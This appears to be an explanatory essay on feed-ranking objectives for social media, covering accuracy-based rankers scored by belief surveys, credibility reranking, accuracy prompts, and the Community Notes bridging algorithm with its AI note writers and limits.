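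Stray and the researcher Renée DiResta have built MySky, a feed on Bluesky that had more than 60,000 daily users by September 2026. It scores posts for how engaging and how constructive they are, and users decide how much each score counts. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that the constructiveness score builds on the same Jigsaw tools as the bridging rankers. Its use shows that some people want a feed like this. But because they chose it themselves, comparing them with other users won't show how the feed affects their beliefs.

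People who think these small effects matter point out that affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so a fall of 1.5 degrees would undo about two and a half years of that rise. One-off efforts to reduce hostility lower it by 5.4 degrees on average, but the effect wears off, whereas a ranking can run indefinitely. The trial doesn't support Stray's stronger claim that the effects of a new ranking are permanent and "potentially compounding". Nobody surveyed participants after the rankings stopped, and according to the paper, users had probably finished adjusting by the end of the trial, in which case the direct effect would not keep growing.

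A change of 1.5 degrees in a gap of 40 could still be worthwhile if it took little effort to achieve. But it doesn't address the complaint that feeds leave people confused about facts. The estimated effect on knowledge was close to zero and slightly negative, and ranking more people's feeds this way wouldn't turn it into a gain.

The financial effect of reranking also depends on the platform. In Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, reranking cut participants' time on Facebook by about 7% and raised their time on X by about 16%. If those figures held for all users, X could make money from a less hostile feed, while Facebook would lose some advertising revenue.

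## Ranking objectives that reward accurate beliefs

None of the rankings in the field trials learned from what users ended up believing. A platform could learn from that directly, by asking its users factual questions and treating wrong answers as a cost. It would choose the ranking that gives the highest value of

$$J = E - \lambda \bar{B}$$

Here $E$ is engagement, in whatever units the platform uses, and $\bar{B}$ is the audience's average Brier score on questions with known answers. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much engagement the platform would give up to make its audience's beliefs more accurate. If $\lambda$ is zero, the feed is an ordinary engagement-ranked feed.

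The formula still includes engagement because people can't learn from a feed they no longer open. In the attention model described earlier, penalizing a platform for each day its users held a false belief would also give it a reason to answer sooner.

Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that clicks mostly capture quick reactions, and that platforms should survey users to learn what they value on reflection. The accuracy objective also relies on surveys, but these cover facts, so it can count an answer as wrong even if the user is happy with it.

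### Accuracy is not agreement

In the divided audience from the first section, half the people think a true claim is 90% likely and half think it is 10% likely. The table compares two ways of changing their beliefs.

| | Believers | Doubters | Gap | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 10% | 80 points | 0.41 |
| Everyone moves to the middle | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Only the doubters move | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 0.085 |

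The last row scores about three times better on accuracy than the middle row, even though people still disagree. A platform that rewarded accuracy would therefore favor the last row, while one that rewarded agreement would favor the middle row.

Moving everyone to 50% improves the average score but makes half the audience much worse informed, since the believers' score rises from 0.01 to 0.25. A platform using this objective should therefore check group scores as well as the average.

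### From a survey to a ranking

The platform would start with a bank of claims whose truth or falsity is well established, then ask a random sample of users how likely they think each claim is to be true. The sample should include people who recently left the platform, since surveying only active users can give misleading results.

Next, the platform has to find out how the feed changes those answers. Because people partly choose what they see, it would need to show one randomly chosen group more posts of a certain kind than another, and survey both groups later.

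This step requires a large sample. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, detecting a one-point difference with 80% probability takes about 14,000 people per group. A single post might move belief by only a tenth of a point, and detecting that would take 1.4 million people per group. The platform would therefore have to measure effects for broad kinds of post and use a model to estimate the rest.

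Finally, it would train the ranker on those estimates. If a post raises someone's belief in a true claim from $q$ to $q + \delta$, her Brier score falls by

$$2\delta(1-q) - \delta^2$$

A post that raises belief by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the score by about 0.001 for someone who starts at 50%, but by only 0.0002 for someone who starts at 90%.

In the first section's invented example, a post explaining a finding scored 0.10 for engagement and a post disputing it scored 0.27. Suppose the first post raises a reader's belief in the finding by a tenth of a percentage point, the second lowers it by the same amount, and $\lambda$ is 100. For a reader who is 50% confident in the finding, the scores become 0.20 and 0.17, so the explanation now ranks higher. For a reader who is 90% confident, they become 0.12 and 0.25, and the post disputing the finding still ranks higher.

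Tailoring the feed like this requires the platform to guess what each user believes, which many people would find intrusive. The platform could instead use one average effect for everyone, but that would be somewhat less accurate.

There seems to be no published trial of a feed trained on this full objective, but platforms and researchers have tried several substitutes that are easier to implement.

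### Scoring posts instead of beliefs

A platform could rank posts by their credibility and hope that accurate beliefs follow. Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, define a post's credibility as the chance that a random human rater would say it isn't misinformation. Their program takes a finished feed and reorders it to minimize

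$$\alpha D - \sum_p q_p c_p$$

where $c_p$ is the credibility of the post now in position $p$ and $q_p$ is the chance that the user scrolls that far. $D$ adds up how many places each post has moved, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for moving posts.

Suppose the top two posts have credibilities of 0.3 and 0.9, and the user has an 80% chance of seeing the first position and a 64% chance of seeing the second. Swapping the posts raises the credibility sum by 0.096. Each post moves one place, so $D$ is 2, and the program makes the swap if $\alpha$ is below 0.048. The program needs only the order of the posts, so a browser extension could run it without the platform's help.

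The credibility figures come from Community Notes on X, which users write and then rate for helpfulness. If 30 raters find a note calling a post misleading helpful and 10 don't, the post's credibility is 10/40 = 0.25. A language model also checks the post against news articles, and its vote counts as ten ratings. If it finds nothing wrong with the post, the credibility rises to 20/50 = 0.40.

Bayiz and colleagues tested the method on simulated feeds of 50 posts ranked by likes. The method's trade-off between credibility and the original ranking came within 7% of the best possible. No users saw these feeds, so the test can't show whether anyone would have become better informed.

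The method also doesn't solve the selection problem, because a feed can misrepresent the evidence even when every post in it is credible. Researchers could detect that error by surveying users' beliefs, but not by scoring each post separately.

### Reminders to think about accuracy

Another approach is to leave the ranking unchanged and remind people to consider whether something is true before they share it. In 2021, Gordon Pennycook, Ziv Epstein and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had privately messaged more than 5,000 Twitter users who had shared links from unreliable sites, asking each to judge the accuracy of one non-political headline. Afterwards, these users shared news from somewhat higher-quality sources.

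Pennycook and David Rand later combined 20 of their group's survey experiments, with nearly 27,000 participants. The prompts cut people's intention to share false headlines by about 10% compared with the control groups. A replication by another team, led by Jon Roozenbeek, found a smaller effect than the original study.

These prompts are cheap and don't require the platform to decide what is true. But they work on people who could recognize a falsehood if they stopped to think. Someone who sincerely believes that vaccines cause autism can think carefully about whether the claim is accurate and still share it.

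### How Community Notes uses disagreement

The largest working substitute is Community Notes itself, which X shows below posts once enough raters who usually disagree have found a note helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the method while the program was still a Twitter pilot. It predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

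A rating of "helpful" now counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The term $\mu$ reflects how generous raters are in general, and $i_u$ how generous this rater is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the program calculates from past ratings without data on anyone's party. The remaining term, $i_n$, measures the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint.

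Only $i_n$ counts towards the note's score. The program penalizes large values of $i_n$ five times as heavily as large values of $f_n$, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoint wherever it can. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes that score between these thresholds need more ratings. The live system adds further checks.

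Suppose left-wing raters sit at −1 and right-wing raters at 1, all are equally generous, and $\mu$ is 0.3. Note A gets an average of 0.95 from left-wing raters and 0.05 from right-wing raters. Note B gets 0.8 from left-wing raters and 0.7 from right-wing raters. If we ignore the penalties, $i_n$ is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for A and 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 for B, so only B appears. If nine in ten raters were left-wing, a simple average would put A ahead, by 0.86 to 0.79.

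Agreement between political opponents is evidence of accuracy because their biases push in different directions. Suppose a note criticizes a right-wing politician's post. If the note is correct, a left-wing rater approves it 90% of the time and a right-wing rater 30%. If it is wrong, those rates fall to 60% and 5%. If the two raters judge independently, both would approve a correct note 27% of the time and a wrong one 3% of the time. They are therefore nine times as likely to both approve a correct note as a wrong one, while the left-wing rater alone is only 1.5 times as likely to.

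By the same numbers, however, 73% of correct notes fail. The argument also does not hold if both sides share the same misconception.

Wojcik and colleagues tested whether the notes informed people by showing them to randomly chosen survey respondents and asking whether they agreed with the tweet's claims. Notes picked by the algorithm reduced agreement with misleading claims about as much as journalists' fact-checks did. This is the closest anyone has come to the accuracy objective in practice, since the researchers chose the algorithm partly for its effect on beliefs. They also found that asking people whether a tweet was accurate missed much of this effect, so a belief survey should ask about the claim itself.

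### True notes that never appear

A rule that requires agreement works poorly for facts that one side rejects. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the program across languages, warns that it may neglect verifiable but contentious claims. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, gives the example of claims that officials had rigged the vote count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claims, and both people and AI programs wrote notes on them, but none was approved.

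Divides other than party also matter. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 213 million ratings, placing people on two scales instead of one. One scale matched left and right, and they interpret the other as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those near neutral on the trust scale, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. This could be a serious weakness on settled scientific questions, where a correction often has to cite institutions that some readers distrust.

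Adding a trust scale wouldn't be enough to get these notes published, because their intercepts ($i_n$) were low in both versions of the model. Andreou and Sirivianos accept that some of the notes may be less helpful, and leave open whether X should show them. X would have to decide whether to publish a note that convinces only people who trust health agencies.

Many false claims also get no note. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the false claims about the 2026 US midterms that it identified on X, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Election claims are a hard test for Community Notes because the system depends on agreement between raters.

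Meta replaced professional fact-checkers with a similar program in the United States. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, reports that Instagram's notes there covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. Meta cites its 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, but Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, replies that such totals reveal little about whether the notes work. After the midterms, Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that some of Meta's notes were not fact-checks.

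### Speed, effects and AI writers

Once a Community Note appears on a post, it slows the post's spread. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and another in which spread fell by 62% on average. They also cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were judged entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues run the program at X, but other researchers did these studies.

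The total benefit depends on when the note arrives. If the note cuts later reposts by 46% but half of all reposts would have come before it, total reposts fall by 23%. If 80% would have come before it, they fall by only 9%. Among notes that get a verdict, the median wait is about six hours, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Most notes never get a verdict. DiResta and two journalists report in *Briefing* (2026) that 88% are stuck waiting for more ratings.

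In September 2025 X began letting AI programs write notes, while leaving the ratings to people. By September 2026 the number of notes rated helpful each day had risen by 86%, and Miller and colleagues attribute part of the increase to AI writers. X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of all helpful notes in June 2026. On posts where it and another writer both proposed a note, it came first 60% of the time.

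The quality of AI and human notes is hard to compare because AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. R Street Institute found that raters judged 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes helpful in the program's first seven months.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Only 13% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of the human notes, partly because the AI notes usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings. When the researchers counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

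Raters near the political center scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a 0-to-1 scale. The advantage shrank for raters closer to either extreme, faster on the right. AI notes also did well on health, medicine and conspiracy theories, which is encouraging for settled questions.

High ratings don't guarantee accuracy, though. X trained one of the Community Writer's two models on past ratings so that it would write notes people find helpful. If most raters share a misconception, this training will favour notes that don't correct it.

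### Who decides what is settled

Any objective based on accuracy needs a standard for which claims are true, and critics will ask who sets it. Even careful people disagree about hard cases. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had two assistants label 300 YouTube videos as either conspiratorial or extreme, or as neither. Their agreement was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

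The researchers then told language models to rank such videos lower. The videos became substantially less prominent in reconstructed recommendation lists, though no viewers used the new lists. A model that labelled videos for the study caught 88% of those that people in the end judged problematic, but 38% of the videos it flagged were not problematic. A platform that scored users' beliefs against an answer key would not have to label every video, but it would still have to defend each answer in the key.

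A panel drawn from both parties could choose the questions. The evidence for mixed juries is reasonably good. Wojcik and colleagues cite research in which small, politically balanced groups predicted professional fact-checkers' verdicts on headlines. But a jury that had to agree on the answers would fail on the questions where the answer key matters most. In the Gallup polls mentioned earlier, about a third of Republicans blamed human activity for warming. At that rate, the chance that at least four of six randomly chosen Republicans would accept this is 10%.

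It might work better to ask the jury whether a question is clear and whether the answer key reports expert opinion fairly. Someone who doubts climate scientists can still confirm what those scientists think. Nobody has tested this proposal on a feed.

Asking questions that resolve later avoids some of the argument over what is true, because nobody has to declare the answer in advance. For example, a survey could ask how likely it is that the United States will record more measles cases next year than this year, with the answers scored once the count is published. Someone must still choose whose count to use. But many settled questions never resolve in this way. A person could predict measles cases well and still think that vaccines cause autism.

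### Accurate beliefs by misleading means

The objective measures only whether people end up with accurate beliefs, so it would reward a false story that led them to a true conclusion. An invented account of a child dying of measles could raise confidence in vaccines and improve the platform's score. Hiding every real study whose findings happened to go against the true conclusion could have the same effect.

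Asking about related facts can show when a false message makes beliefs more accurate on one question but less accurate on another. Suppose a campaign claims that vaccines never have serious side effects. It raises belief in the true claim that vaccines don't cause autism from 70% to 90%, which lowers the Brier score on that question from 0.09 to 0.01. But it also raises belief in the false claim about side effects from 20% to 60%, which raises that score from 0.04 to 0.36. The average score gets worse, rising from 0.065 to 0.185.

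A made-up anecdote that changes no other belief would still be allowed. The platform would therefore also need limits on method, such as refusing to promote fabricated stories whatever their effect on the survey results. With these limits, it may fail to persuade some people whom a misleading story would have persuaded. But users who found out that a platform had deceived them, even in support of a true claim, would have good reason to distrust its next correction.

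### Teaching to the test

A platform could also improve its score by teaching users only about the questions on the survey. Suppose the question bank holds 1,000 questions and the platform knows which 50 the next survey will use. If it lowers the average Brier score on those 50 by 0.10 and changes nothing else, the measured improvement is 0.10, but the average improvement across the whole bank is only 0.005.

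Keeping the questions secret and drawing them at random after people have used the feed removes this advantage. On average, the survey would then measure the true gain of 0.005. An outside body would have to run the draw and retire questions once they became public. This protects against cramming for particular questions, but it can't help if the question bank covers the wrong subjects.

A ranker trained only on settled questions may learn that confident posts improve the score, then promote equally confident posts about questions that experts still dispute. The obvious remedy is to also train it on open questions that will resolve later, because people's Brier scores on those questions are best, on average, when they have the right amount of doubt.

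A platform needs results from many questions before it adjusts its ranking, because adjusting after every result would often reward overconfidence. As the section on AI summaries showed, being 95% sure of a claim that the evidence supports at 60% worsens the expected score by 0.12. But on any single such claim, an audience that is 95% sure has a 60% chance of scoring better than one that is 60% sure. It takes about 30 independent questions for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error.

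### If an owner or a government controls the key

The more an answer key affects what people see, the more someone gains by controlling it. Chris Krebs ran the US agency that debunked election rumors on its Rumor Control website in 2020, and President Trump fired him after the election. DiResta attributes the firing to the debunking. A platform that took its answers from one government agency would be open to the same pressure.

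*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that bridging eases this worry because users decide collectively which corrections appear. Community Notes only partly supports this argument. DiResta and co-authors report that in September 2026, six accounts run by X wrote 55% of all the notes that raters found helpful. Raters can still reject X's notes, but they can choose only from the notes that have been written. Small groups may also be able to manipulate the ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos cite simulations in which coordinated raters changed which notes appeared.

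Publishing the data makes some abuses easier to catch. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced 99.7% of the program's decisions using X's public code and ratings. A public comment submitted to Meta's Oversight Board (2025) complains that neither Meta nor TikTok releases comparable data on contributors.

The equivalent for a belief survey would be to publish each question after use, along with its answer, the evidence and the anonymous responses, so that outsiders could recompute the score. Recomputing it wouldn't reveal whether the survey's owner had left out an awkward question, so several independent bodies would need the right to add questions that the owner couldn't remove. A government could still overrule these bodies by law, and publication would reveal the change but not prevent it.
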